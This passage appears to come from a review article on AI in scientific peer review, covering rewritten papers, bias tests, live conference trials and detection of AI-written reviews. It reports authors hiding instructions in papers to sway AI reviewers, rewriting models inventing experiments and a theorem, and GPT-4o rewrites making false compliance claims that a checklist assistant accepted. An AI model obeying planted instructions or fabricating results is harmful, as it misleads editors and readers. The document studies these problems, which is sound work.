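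Baumann and colleagues inspected the changes in five rewritten papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most were changes of style, such as more confident abstracts and longer lists of contributions. However, one paper gained an invented experiment with invented accuracy figures, and another gained a theorem that the original did not prove. Part of the 0.45 may therefore come from fabrication that could also fool human reviewers.

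The rewritten papers also became more alike. Baumann and colleagues measured this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar content and wording. The average similarity between the abstracts and introductions of different papers rose from 0.497 before rewriting to 0.529 after, or 6.5%, which is large relative to the normal variation between pairs. They report 6,903 pairs, but 60 papers form only 1,770, so it is unclear exactly which versions they compared. If researchers routinely rewrote their papers this way, an AI reviewer's preferences would shape how people write papers as well as which papers are accepted.

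### How much of the gain is clearer writing

Some of the higher scores may be deserved, since venues ask reviewers to judge clarity and human reviewers reward it too. A paper that answers its readers' likely questions is better for it, even if a model wrote the answers. Baumann and colleagues reply that the rewriting adds no evidence, is unsupervised, and would make papers more alike even if it made them clearer. These are good reasons to dislike the practice, but they do not show that the papers failed to improve. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, point out that when the science is held fixed, a change in score alone cannot show whether the cause was clearer presentation or manipulation. Baumann and colleagues did not have human reviewers score both versions without knowing which was which.

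In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reworded only the abstracts of 80 rejected conference papers, about 3.5% of the text. They compared eight AI reviews of each paper before the change with eight after it. When they counted the best of three kinds of rewording, the scores of about 38% of papers rose significantly. Those papers gained an average of 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini.

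These figures overstate the effect because the average gain leaves out papers whose scores did not rise significantly. With three attempts and a 5% significance test, chance alone could produce a "success" for up to about 14% of papers. In a further test on 20 published *Nature Communications* papers, rewording worked on four with Gemini but only one with GPT-5.4 Mini, the number expected by chance.

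The rewordings raised scores for soundness and contribution more than scores for presentation, although the methods and results had not changed. This suggests that clearer writing was not the main cause, since it should have raised presentation scores most. The most effective rewordings were also slightly less fluent than the originals, as measured by how predictable the text is. Human reviewers may let a good abstract influence their view of the methods too, but the experiment included no human reviewers.

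Macharla Vasu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 rewrite the 504 ICLR 2026 papers in their sample in a confident and a cautious style without changing the findings, then gave both versions to six AI reviewers. All six gave the confident version the higher score more often than the cautious one, from 1.3 times as often (Gemini 3.5 Flash) to 7 times as often (Claude Sonnet 4.6). With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer, 21.0% of the papers cleared the acceptance threshold only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the cautious one.

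The effect is mostly a penalty for caution. All six models scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only two scored the confident versions significantly above them. The cautious versions were extreme, with 13.6 hedging words such as "may" or "suggests" per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. A human reviewer might also mark down a paper that hedged this much, since its authors would seem unsure of their results. Still, the penalty discourages caution, even though ARR lists conclusions broader than the evidence as a fault in papers.

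A more confident tone cannot explain all of the gain from paper laundering, because the rewrites added a net 23 hedging words per paper. The rewriting model was given the review and could address the criticisms in it, which may have mattered more than tone.

Reviewers could once reasonably treat polished prose as a sign of good research, because the two tended to go together. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that among manuscripts written with AI help, more complex language now goes with weaker work. Human and AI reviewers who rely on polish will increasingly favour weaker papers.

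### Hidden instructions

Some authors have tried to influence AI reviewers more directly, by hiding instructions in their papers. These instructions ask for a favourable review in text that a model reads but a human reader does not see. The practice became public in 2025, and Wang and colleagues cite an audit from July of that year that found such instructions in 18 preprints. The audit counts only cases noticed in public preprints, so it is weak evidence of how common the practice is among submissions.

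Whether a hidden instruction raises a paper's score depends heavily on the model. Li and colleagues had 12 models review each paper with and without one. A substantial share of the papers that a model had rated below 8 without the instruction reached 8 or more with it, but the share differed sharply between model families. In an earlier test that they cite, acceptance rose to nearly 100% for the most susceptible models, while Wang and colleagues report that some models resist such instructions.

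Comparing the models' promotion rates requires care because their baseline ratings differed. Without any hidden instruction, Llama-3.3-70B rated nearly every ICLR 2025 paper 8 or higher, leaving only a handful to promote, whereas GPT-5.4 rated very few that high. Their promotion rates may therefore cover quite different sets of papers.

ICLR 2026 classed hidden instructions to AI reviewers as research misconduct. CVPR 2026 called them an ethics violation that can lead to desk rejection. ICML 2026 also threatened desk rejection, although its organisers planted their own hidden instructions to catch reviewers who broke its AI rules. At a venue that bans AI reviews, an author's hidden instruction can sway only reviewers who break the ban.

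Venues can search submissions for hidden text, but they have no such check for rewriting, because a rewritten paper looks like any other paper edited with AI help, which most venues allow. Invented results are misconduct, but someone has to detect them. Rewriting is therefore likely to be a more lasting problem than hidden instructions, even though hidden instructions can have a larger effect on a susceptible model.

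### How alike AI reviews are

Baumann and colleagues measured sameness in two ways, again using embeddings. The first is the average similarity between different reviews of the same paper, which shows whether a second reviewer adds a new perspective. The second is the average similarity between reviews of different papers, which shows whether a reviewer writes much the same thing about every paper.

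They applied the second measure to all 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026, of which an AI-text detector had labelled 15,899 as fully machine-written. They then applied both measures to simulated reviews that GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for the 60 sampled papers. The last column of the table gives the effect size, the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread.

| Reviews compared | Human | AI | Effect size |
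|---|---|---|---|
| Different papers, real ICLR reviews | 0.467 (includes AI-assisted reviews) | 0.486 | 0.29 |
| Same paper, simulated AI reviewers | 0.811 | 0.882 | 1.47 |
| Different papers, simulated Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.470 | 0.553 | 1.41 |
| Different papers, simulated GPT-5.1 | 0.470 | 0.646 | 3.55 |

An effect size of 0.29 is small. If both sets of similarities follow bell curves of the same width, a random pair of AI reviews would be more alike than a random pair of other reviews about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. For an effect size of 1.47, the figure is about 85%. The AI reviews at ICLR were longer, which explains part of the effect. Among reviews of similar length, it fell to 0.14. It was 0.35 when Baumann and colleagues compared only the weaknesses and questions, so the sameness extends beyond stock phrases in the summaries.

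The simulated reviews were more alike largely because they all came from one prompt and two models, whereas ICLR's reviewers presumably used many of both. The simulated reviews also reused phrases heavily. A question about how "the method" handles something appeared in 21.7% of Claude's reviews, while the most common phrase in the real AI reviews appeared in 0.8% of them. The simulation is therefore a better guide than the ICLR figures to a venue that runs one system on every paper, as AAAI did, but a worse guide to reviewers who each use their own chatbot.

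Embeddings capture both the content of a review and its wording, so Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, instead had GPT-6 Luna list the separate problems each review raised and match them across reviews of the same paper. The overlap between two reviews is the number of problems they share, divided by the number in the shorter list. At ICLR the average overlap rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027. A third review added 5.46 new problems to the first two in 2027, down from 6.12 in 2026. Three reviews together still raised 19 distinct problems, one fewer than in 2026, so authors have not lost much feedback yet.

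AI use explains part of this rise. In 2026 and 2027, two reviews of the same paper overlapped 4.5 points more when a detector flagged both as AI-written or AI-edited than when it flagged neither. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that models reviewing the *Nature* papers repeated one another's criticisms much more often than people did. A shared writing style accounts for little of the gap, because having a model rewrite human reviews without changing their points raised the overlap by less than one point. But overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some of those reviewers may have taken their points from a model and written them up in their own words, which a detector would miss.

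### What a third similar review adds

Three reviews are useful to an area chair because their mistakes partly cancel. One reviewer is too harsh, another misses a flaw, and the average is closer to the truth than most single opinions. This works only if the reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose each of $n$ reviewers gives the paper's true quality plus an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two reviewers correlate at $\rho$. The variance of the error in the average score is

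$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 + (n-1)\rho\right)$$

With independent reviewers ($\rho = 0$) this is $\sigma^2/n$. The number of independent reviews that would give the same accuracy is therefore

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

| Correlation between errors | Three reviews are worth | Nine reviews are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
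| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When errors correlate at $\rho = 0.4$, increasing the number of reviews from three to nine adds the equivalent of less than half an independent opinion. The total can never exceed the equivalent of $1/\rho = 2.5$ independent opinions, however many reviews a conference collects.

Researchers have measured such correlations in models that judge other kinds of text. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which made them worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, or about 50 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, built 21 judges from several models and prompts and found they were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and at 0.34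 between families. If this carries over to reviewing, a venue would gain more by adding another company's model than by giving the same model a new persona, but the result would still fall far short of independent reviewers. Nobody can calculate this figure exactly for peer review, because papers have no agreed true score to measure errors against.

Human reviewers' errors are also correlated, since reviewers in one field share training and fashions. The particular danger with models is that an area chair may not know the reviews are related. Three reviews that name the same weakness look like independent confirmation, but one model may have written all of them. Gaming makes this worse. Baumann and colleagues' rewrites raised scores with all three reviewing models, so an author who wrote for one model would also have gained with the others, whereas persuading one human reviewer does not influence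 the next.

### Author names, affiliations and language

Human reviewers favour well-known institutions when they can see the authors' names. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* (Wang, 2026) cites a test in which GPT-3.5 accepted abstracts from prestigious institutions 1.7 percentage points more often than others, compared with a gap of 12.5 points in earlier research on human reviewers. The comparison is loose because the figures come from different studies and the GPT-3.5 test used only 30 abstracts.

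Other tests found clearer bias in models. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) changed the authors' affiliation, gender, seniority and publication record on otherwise identical papers. The models strongly favoured highly ranked institutions. Seniority and past publications could tip decisions on borderline papers, and gender had a smaller effect that appeared in only some models. Before a model prints a rating, it assigns a probability to each possible number, and the authors' identity affected these probabilities more than the printed ratings. *Prestige over merit* (2025) found a similar result in an experiment on more than 1,000 economics papers. Models could tell strong papers from weak ones, but they gave significantly higher ratings to papers bearing the names of top male authors or elite institutions than to the same papers without names.

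Two studies from 2026 found no such bias, though neither was well suited to detecting it. Wang gave 200 published organ transplantation papers to five open-weight models, each time with a prestigious affiliation, a less prestigious one or none, and asked them to guess which quarter of the journal rankings each paper came from. Affiliation made no significant difference for any model, although Qwen 2.5 (p = 0.054) and Gemma 2 (p = 0.08) came close. Qwen placed 71 papers in the top half with the prestigious affiliation, 61 with the less prestigious one and 57 with none. Bias would produce this order, but it could still be chance. The contrast between affiliations was also weak, because the "less prestigious" institution was the Walter Reed Army Institute, a well-known medical research centre. The models also guessed the correct quarter for at most 35% of papers, compared with 25% for random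 guessing.

Alharbi's August 2026 audit also compared these three conditions, on 165 ICLR 2026 submissions. Qwen2.5-VL's average score was 7.43 without names, 7.44 with prestigious affiliations and 7.38 with obscure ones, and Pixtral-Large's scores barely changed either. Affiliation also made no difference to how many planted errors the models found. But the obscure institutions were fictitious, so the audit tested unfamiliar names, not institutions with a poor reputation. With text alone, both models gave clearly rejected and clearly accepted papers almost the same average score, between 7.0 and 7.2. Affiliation may therefore have had little effect because the models' scores hardly respond to differences between papers at all.

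AI reviewers may be less biased than people against non-native English. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite a study of submissions to the journal *Stroke*, which found that papers from countries where English is not the main language were rated lower and accepted less often, even after statistical adjustment. They also cite preliminary evidence that people rate the same abstract lower when its English sounds non-native. In their own experiment with the 504 ICLR papers, six AI reviewers gave nearly identical average scores to versions written in native-like and non-native-like English. The test could have detected a bias, because the three commercial models strongly favored the native-like versions when told to give weight to style. Both versions were grammatical, so the result may not hold for papers with language errors.

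Venues can reduce identity bias by hiding author names, as many conferences already do for human reviewers, though some journals still show them. Hiding names works less well for a model that can search the web or that saw the paper's preprint, with names, during training.

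## Trials in live conferences and journals

Most of the evidence so far comes from models reviewing papers outside the official process, where a bad AI review did little harm. Since 2024 a few venues have used models on live submissions. These trials range from the most cautious, in which the model only advised authors before the deadline, to the boldest, in which it wrote a full review that decision-makers could read.

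### Advice to authors before the deadline

NeurIPS authors must attach a checklist of 15 questions, such as whether the paper discusses its limitations and reports error bars. They answer yes, no or not applicable and justify each answer. Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues offered authors at the 2024 conference an assistant that checked these answers (*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, 2024). It sent GPT-4 one question at a time, with the author's answer, NeurIPS's guidance on the question and the text of the paper. GPT-4 returned comments and a score, displayed as green (no significant concerns) or orange (needs improvement). The assistant showed this feedback to the author but not to reviewers or organisers.

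Authors volunteered, and 539 of them filled in a survey of their expectations. They then made 234 submissions, covering 184 papers. Only 63 authors answered the survey afterwards. About 70% of those said the assistant was useful, and about 70% said they would change their paper or checklist. The share who found the assistant useful was about 20 points lower than the share of the same people who had expected to.

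One reason may be that the assistant found fault with every submission. It marked between 8 and 13 of the 15 answers orange on each one, and 12 or more on over half, which gave authors little idea of what to fix first. Of the 52 survey responses that described a problem, 20 cited inaccuracy and 14 cited excessive strictness. GPT-4 mistook one paper's thought experiment for a real experiment and asked for details of the setup. It also classified another paper as involving human subjects because the text discussed "interpretability".

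Authors' changes mostly concerned the checklist. Of the 35 responses that described planned changes, 14 mentioned fuller justifications of checklist answers and 6 mentioned adding details about experiments, datasets or computing. When authors rewrote a justification between two runs of the assistant, they more than doubled its length over half the time. A longer justification can help readers find information in the paper, but it can also serve only to satisfy the assistant.

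Goldberg's team tested how easily authors could raise their scores by changing only their justifications. They had GPT-4o rewrite the justifications for all 234 submissions over three rounds, using the assistant's comments. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. Some rewrites described hardware that the paper never mentioned or gave a placeholder web address as the code repository, and the assistant accepted these answers. This does no harm when only the author sees the result, but a conference that used the same assistant to screen submissions would reward authors for falsely claiming compliance.

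Google's Paper Assistant Tool gave ICML 2026 authors comments on their whole papers. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* (Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues) reports that the tool handled about 4,500 papers between 14 and 26 January and usually returned comments within half an hour. Of the 869 authors who replied to a survey, 73.3% called the comments very or mostly helpful, and 92.1% said they would use the tool again. Among those with experimental results, 31% said the comments had prompted them to run new experiments.

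Jayaram and Cohen-Addad work at Google, which built the tool, and wrote the account with ICML's program chairs. Even if every response concerned a different paper, the responses cover fewer than one paper in five. ICML offered a voucher to any author whose account on OpenReview, the website that handles the reviewing, was more than a month old. If it had withheld some vouchers at random, it could have compared the two groups' reviews and acceptance rates. That would have been unpopular, but it would have shown whether the tool improved papers as well as pleasing authors.

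### Private feedback to reviewers at ICLR 2025

ICLR did run a randomised trial, which Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025; a later version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026). The trial tested a system that commented on human reviews rather than on the papers. Before reviewing began, the team randomly split the submissions into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of a paper's reviews would get feedback. An hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, the system posted suggestions that only the reviewer and the program chairs could see, and the reviewer could ignore them.

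The system ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two copies of the model drafted suggestions from the review and the paper, a third merged the drafts, a fourth removed incorrect or petty suggestions, and a fifth put the result into a standard format. Automated tests then blocked feedback that, for example, only restated the reviewer's point. Processing each review took about a minute and cost about 50 cents.

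The system looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It was meant to sharpen a reviewer's existing points and never to add new ones. One reviewer asked only "How is the performance on Llama?" The system pointed to a table of results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 on a named dataset. Such corrections were rare because the system had to be certain of a misunderstanding and quote the passage that proved it. Nearly all of its suggestions were requests to be more specific.

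ICLR selected 22,467 reviews for feedback and kept 22,364 as a control group. Only 18,946 of the selected reviews received feedback, though people often describe the trial as giving feedback on more than 20,000. The system rated 2,692 of the others good enough already, and automated tests blocked the feedback on the remaining 829. Together, these two groups make up 16% of the selected reviews. Thakkar and colleagues give 7.9%, which is the share of all reviews at the conference.

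| Outcome | Control group | Feedback group |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews updated | 9.4% | 26.6% of those that received feedback |
| Average growth of a review | 7 words | 21 words |
| Reviewers who changed a score before the authors replied | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Average length of the authors' reply | 807 words | 855 words |
| Average length of the reviewer's answer | 110 words | 116 words |
| Reviewers who changed a score after the authors replied | 30.6% | 31.7% |
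| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

The usually quoted figure of 27% includes reviewers who would have edited their reviews anyway. Judging by the control group, about a third of the updates would have happened without feedback. Of all the reviews selected for feedback, including those that received none, at least 22.4% were updated. The feedback therefore persuaded roughly 13 to 17 in every 100 reviewers to revise.

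There is good but narrow evidence that the revisions improved the reviews. Two AI researchers compared the first and final versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the final version in 89. The team drew these 100 from reviewers who had followed more than 60% of the suggestions, so the test shows that a reviewer who takes most of the advice usually ends up with a better review. In ICLR's summary of the trial, *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, Zou and Thakkar write that the feedback improved review quality in 89% of cases, which readers could easily take to mean 89% of all the reviews.

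Length may also have influenced the result. Reviewers who updated after feedback added 80 words on average, and Thakkar and colleagues cite earlier work showing that length sways people who judge reviews. The judges also saw no control reviews that reviewers had revised without feedback, and those may have improved too. Across the whole feedback group, reviews grew by an average of 14 words more than in the control group. Reviewers adopted 12,222 of the 69,836 suggestions, according to a count by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had also written the suggestions.

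Feedback had no significant effect on average scores or acceptance rates. But with about 3,850 papers in the control group and 7,700 in the treatment group, the trial was too small to estimate the effect on acceptance precisely. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 0.3 percentage points to a rise of 3.3. At a conference of ICLR's size, a rise of three points would mean about 350 more accepted papers.

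Reviewers were lukewarm about the AI feedback. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed 51 of them and interviewed nine. On a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, respondents rated the feedback 4.24 for usefulness and 3.88 for being constructive, neither significantly different from neutral. They rated its relevance and their willingness to use it again a little higher, at about 4.5. Some of those who did not revise their reviews found the suggestions redundant or concerned only with wording, and one cited laziness. Respondents did not report feeling less accountable for their reviews.

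In this survey, 57% said they had revised their review, more than twice the rate in the trial. Either the survey attracted unusually engaged reviewers or people remembered being more diligent than they were. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise (a correlation of −0.30), perhaps because they needed the advice less or resisted it more. This was the only significant link among several that Chen and colleagues tested.

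### Reviewers with permission to use a model

ICML 2026 tested what happens when reviewers may consult a language model while they work. Reviewers stated whether they preferred a conservative policy, which banned language models, or a permissive one, which allowed limited help. Authors could insist on the ban for their own papers, but ICML required anyone who did so to be willing to review under it too. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by the program chairs Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, presented authors' consent as the condition for the permissive policy. Each reviewer followed one policy on all assigned papers, and ICML chose the policy at random for a subset of papers and reviewers.

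Kim, Deng and colleagues found that the choice of policy had almost no effect on final decisions, scores or reviewers' confidence, though reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5–7% longer.

The experiment compared two policies rather than model use itself, so it does not show that using a model has no effect. In the survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using a model, and reviewers under the permissive policy did not have to use one. If three quarters of the permissive group did, actual use would differ between the groups by only about 50 percentage points, and the experiment would show about half of any effect a model has. The permissive policy also forbade the uses most likely to change a verdict, such as asking a model for a paper's weaknesses. The result is reassuring for a venue choosing between these two policies, but it provides little evidence about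 reviews that a model writes.

NeurIPS designed a more tightly controlled experiment for its 2026 conference. For each paper a volunteer reviews, it randomly assigns one of three conditions: no assistance, free conversation with a model inside OpenReview, or conversation with structured guidance. Paper authors must also consent. The software records everything that reviewers type and the model returns, so the analysis need not rely on reviewers' memory. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing the condition. A reviewer in the unassisted condition could still open a chatbot in another window, which the log would not capture. The comparison also depends on area chairs' opinions, which may favour length and polish as other people's do.

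### A labelled AI review for every AAAI-26 paper

The largest deployment of AI review so far was at AAAI's 2026 conference, according to King and Worthington. Between August and November 2025, the five-stage GPT-5 system wrote one clearly labelled AI review, without a score or recommendation, for each of the 22,977 papers in full review.

AAAI reviews papers in two phases, and the AI reviews arrived early enough to influence decisions in the first. Each paper in that phase had at least two human reviews and one AI review, and the senior committee could use all of them to decide which papers advanced. Papers that advanced received more human reviews, and their authors could respond to every review, including the AI review. Authors whose papers were rejected in the first phase saw the reviews only with the rejection, so they had no chance to correct an AI error, such as a misread equation,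 that might have influenced the decision.

Biswas and colleagues, who ran the pilot, sent authors and committee members a questionnaire with each human and AI review and received 5,834 responses. Respondents rated AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to 2, AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher for identifying technical errors, 0.61 for raising points that the respondent had not considered, 0.54 for suggestions on presentation, 0.49 for suggestions on research design and 0.48 for thoroughness. Human reviews did better on the other three criteria. Respondents thought AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues (a gap of 0.38), to contain technical errors of their own (0.22) and to make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

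Some questions concerned only the AI reviews:

| Statement | Who answered | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI review was useful | Everyone | 53.9% | 20.2% |
| AI reviews will be useful in future | Everyone | 61.5% | 14.5% |
| It found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching | Committee | 46.6% | 21.3% |
| It missed points a human would probably have caught | Committee | 49.4% | 14.0% |
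| It changed my evaluation or interpretation of the paper | Committee | 13.8% | 55.6% |
| It raised important points that the human reviews omitted | Authors | 34.4% | 37.6% |

Committee members thus reported unusual catches and unusual omissions in the AI reviews at nearly the same rate. The 320 usable written comments suggest what the omissions were. The most frequent complaint was weak judgement of a paper's novelty, significance and impact. Other complaints were nitpicking, excessive length, misreadings and a shallow grasp of the field. The most common praise was that the AI reviews turned criticisms into concrete suggestions for revision. Authors' ratings of thoroughness varied less for AI reviews than for human ones, which fits the common hope that a model might at least protect authors from the laziest reviewers.

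How far to trust the averages depends on who answered:

| Respondents | About AI reviews | About human reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 575 | 2,500 |
| Reviewers | 1,305 | 879 |
| Senior committee members | 117 | 433 |
| Area chairs | 12 | 13 |
| Total | 2,009 | 3,825 |

Most ratings of AI reviews came from the committee, while most ratings of human reviews came from authors, many of whom had just had a paper rejected. A gap between the two averages could partly reflect that difference in mood. The preference for AI reviews was consistently stronger among authors than among the committee, so the pooled figures overstate how much the committee favoured them. AI reviews may also have been rated more highly because they gave no scores, since an author who receives a low score from a human reviewer has a reason to resent that review.

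Participation was voluntary, and very few people took part. Authors' responses about AI reviews cover at most 2.5% of the papers. Strong enthusiasts and strong opponents were probably the most likely to reply, and it is unknown which group was better represented. The statistical tests do not correct for this selection bias. The evidence is thinnest from area chairs, who recommend decisions and gave only 12 responses about AI reviews.

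Everyone also knew which review was the AI's. The 57.8% of respondents who said they had expected AI reviews to be useful may have read them generously, and those who object to AI in peer review on principle, as many did in written comments, may have rated them lower. The label probably does not explain the whole preference, because King and Worthington's three blinded editors leaned the same way.

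AAAI had no control group, since every paper received an AI review, and a comparison with the previous year would not help much because the number of submissions had doubled. The low share of committee members who changed their evaluation could mean that the AI reviews mostly confirmed what people already thought, or that people skimmed them. Even at that rate, counting one committee member per paper, evaluations would have changed on about 3,200 papers. Some of those changes will have corrected a mistake and others will have introduced one, but the survey had no question to distinguish them.

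### Journals

Journals have been slower to adopt AI review publicly. *NEJM AI*, a sister journal of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, has a "Fast Track" that combines human and AI review and promises a result within seven days for selected papers. Scalene (2025), Chris Leonard's newsletter on AI in peer review, describes an editorial of 26 November 2025 in which the journal explained the process. Leonard praises the editors for using the latest models, comparing them with human experts, and printing the prompts and the models' responses in an appendix.

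Publishing the prompts lets outsiders check the method, but it also lets authors test their papers against them before submitting. A journal that selects a few papers for AI review may run less risk than a conference with 23,000 submissions, because its editors can read each AI review carefully.

Seven days is much shorter than the months authors usually wait, but it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the AI review, because editors choose which papers get it. They may choose papers that look strong and easy to assess, which they could have hurried through without a model. To measure the time saved, the journal would have to identify eligible papers first and then send a random half of them through the ordinary process.

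In the trial at *IEEE Transactions on Medical Imaging*, the models also recommend a decision. The comparisons involving *BMJ Open* and a cardiology journal were not live trials, because the model did not affect the outcome of any author's paper.

### Whether decisions improved

None of these trials measured whether using a model improved a venue's decisions. Thakkar and colleagues compared acceptance rates, and Kim, Deng and colleagues compared decisions and scores under two policies. A conference's acceptance rate would stay the same if AI feedback led it to accept 100 sound papers in place of 100 flawed ones, or the reverse.

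It is hard to test whether AI reviews improve acceptance decisions because there is no agreed standard for a correct decision. A venue could repeat the NeurIPS experiment, in which two committees reviewed the same papers, and give one committee AI reviews, but that would measure only consistency. Citations are another possible measure, but they take years to accumulate.

Serious errors are a more promising outcome to measure, because experts can often agree on whether a proof fails or a test set leaked into the training data. A conference could randomise which papers receive an AI review, then pay experts to search the accepted papers from both groups for errors that should have prevented acceptance. The number of papers they would need to audit depends on the size of the effect. If one accepted paper in ten contained such an error and AI reviews halved that rate, the experts would have to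 audit about 430 papers from each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level. If AI reviews only reduced the rate from 10% to 8%, they would need about 3,200 from each group, or 6,400 in total, which is more than the roughly 3,700 papers ICLR accepted in 2025.

Organisers could run a smaller experiment alongside real peer review by giving area chairs sets of papers with known flaws, providing AI reviews to only some of the chairs, and counting how many flawed papers each group recommended. The chairs would know that their recommendations had no real consequences, but the experiment would test whether they act on correct AI criticisms and can also recognise false ones, which the live trials did not test.

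## Undeclared use of AI by reviewers

In the trials at AAAI and ICLR, the organisers ran the model themselves and knew which text it had written. Many reviewers also use language models on their own initiative, often without telling anyone. Researchers estimate how many by using software to classify reviews by wording or content, surveying reviewers, or planting hidden marks that appear in a review if a model read the paper. The results range from about 1% of reviews to more than half of reviewers, largely because the methods count different things.

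### The first estimates

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, made one of the first estimates, from the reviews of AI conferences held after ChatGPT's release. They did not try to judge single reviews. They took one reference collection written by experts and one generated by a model, and worked out what mixture of the two would best explain the new reviews. If $P(x)$ is the probability of a sentence $x$ in expert writing and $Q(x)$ its probability in model writing, the estimated share of model text is the $\alpha$ that makes the observed sentences most likely:

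$$\hat\alpha = \arg\max_{\alpha}\sum_i \log\big((1-\alpha)P(x_i) + \alpha Q(x_i)\big)$$

*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a longer work that includes the study, estimates that models had written or substantially changed, beyond spell-checking, 6.5% to 16.9% of the review text, depending on the conference. Liang and colleagues found no such change in reviews for *Nature* and its sister journals. At the conferences, the share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline, in those whose writers reported low confidence, and among reviewers who were less likely to answer the authors' replies. This pattern would be expected if reviewers turn to models when they are short of time or unsure of the subject.

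A method like this doesn't identify individual reviewers, and it can detect a shift in vocabulary across thousands of reviews that would be undetectable in one. Its weak point is the expert collection. If people start to write more like ChatGPT because they read so much of its output, the estimate rises even if they never use a model.

Latona and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Review Lottery*, classified each of the 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024 and found that at least 15.8% were AI-assisted. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) cites this figure to explain why conferences need better ways to detect such reviews. Latona and colleagues also found that AI-assisted reviews tended to give higher scores. To see whether this affected decisions, they paired papers with similar topics, reviews and scores, only one of which had received an AI-assisted review. That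 paper was 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted, or 4.9 points for papers with borderline scores (p = 0.024 for both).

The higher scores in AI-assisted reviews are consistent with the inflation researchers find when they use models as reviewers. But AI use was not randomly assigned. An unsure or lenient reviewer may be more likely to use a model and might have given a generous score anyway, and the pairing can't remove unmeasured differences between reviewers. When ICML assigned its AI policies at random, Kim, Deng and colleagues found almost no effect on scores or decisions, although even the permissive policy prohibited reviewers from asking a model for its verdict.

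### The 21% figure

The best-known estimate dates from November 2025. Authors at ICLR 2026 had complained about reviews that looked machine-written, and a researcher offered a bounty for an analysis. In response, Emi (2025) ran every review through EditLens, a classifier sold by Emi's company, Pangram, and reported the results in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*. EditLens sorts texts into five categories, from fully human-written through light, medium and heavy AI editing to fully AI-generated. It classified 15,899 of about 75,800 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half.

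As a control, Emi ran EditLens on ICLR's 2022 reviews, which predate ChatGPT. It labelled none of them fully AI-generated and about one in 10,000 heavily edited. Even if it mislabelled one human-written review in 10,000 as fully AI-generated, that would account for only about eight reviews at ICLR 2026. Such errors therefore can't explain the 21%, unless reviewers' prose has changed a great deal since 2022.

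A second classifier gives a similar level. Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, trained theirs on 2021 reviews and on imitations by a DeepSeek model, then applied it to later years:

| Reviews from | ICLR, classified as AI | *Nature Communications*, classified as AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.1% | 0% |
| 2023 | 0% | 0.35% |
| 2024 | 7.3% | 1.7% |
| 2025 | 20.0% | 12.3% |

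The near-zero figures for the early years are the most reassuring evidence for the classifier. The perfect accuracy that Shen and Wang report is less reassuring, because they measured it on the 2021 reviews used for training. All their machine-written examples came from one model and one prompt, so the classifier may miss text produced with others. The journal sample is also small. The 12.3% represents 50 of 406 reviews, and the true share could easily lie between 9% and 16%. Shen and Wang say the sharpest growth at *Nature Communications* came between the third and fourth quarters of 2024, but the classifier flagged only eight reviews in that whole year. The journal figures do show that the practice had spread beyond computer science by 2025.

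### Polished reviews

Reviews that a person wrote and a model then rewrote for style are harder to classify. Many venues allow this use. These reviews express the reviewer's judgement in the model's wording, so a classifier that looks only at wording will tend to confuse them with reviews that a model wrote from scratch.

Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026), in *Sem-Detect*, measured how well detectors distinguish AI reviews from human ones, including human reviews polished by AI. They collected 3,065 human reviews of ICLR and NeurIPS papers from 2021 and 2022, then had four models write 6,768 reviews of the same papers and polish the human reviews without changing their judgements. The first column of figures below is the AUC for telling AI reviews from human ones, where guessing gives 0.5. The second is the AUC when polished human reviews also count as human. The last is the share of AI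 reviews that a detector catches when set to wrongly flag only one in 1,000 unpolished human reviews.

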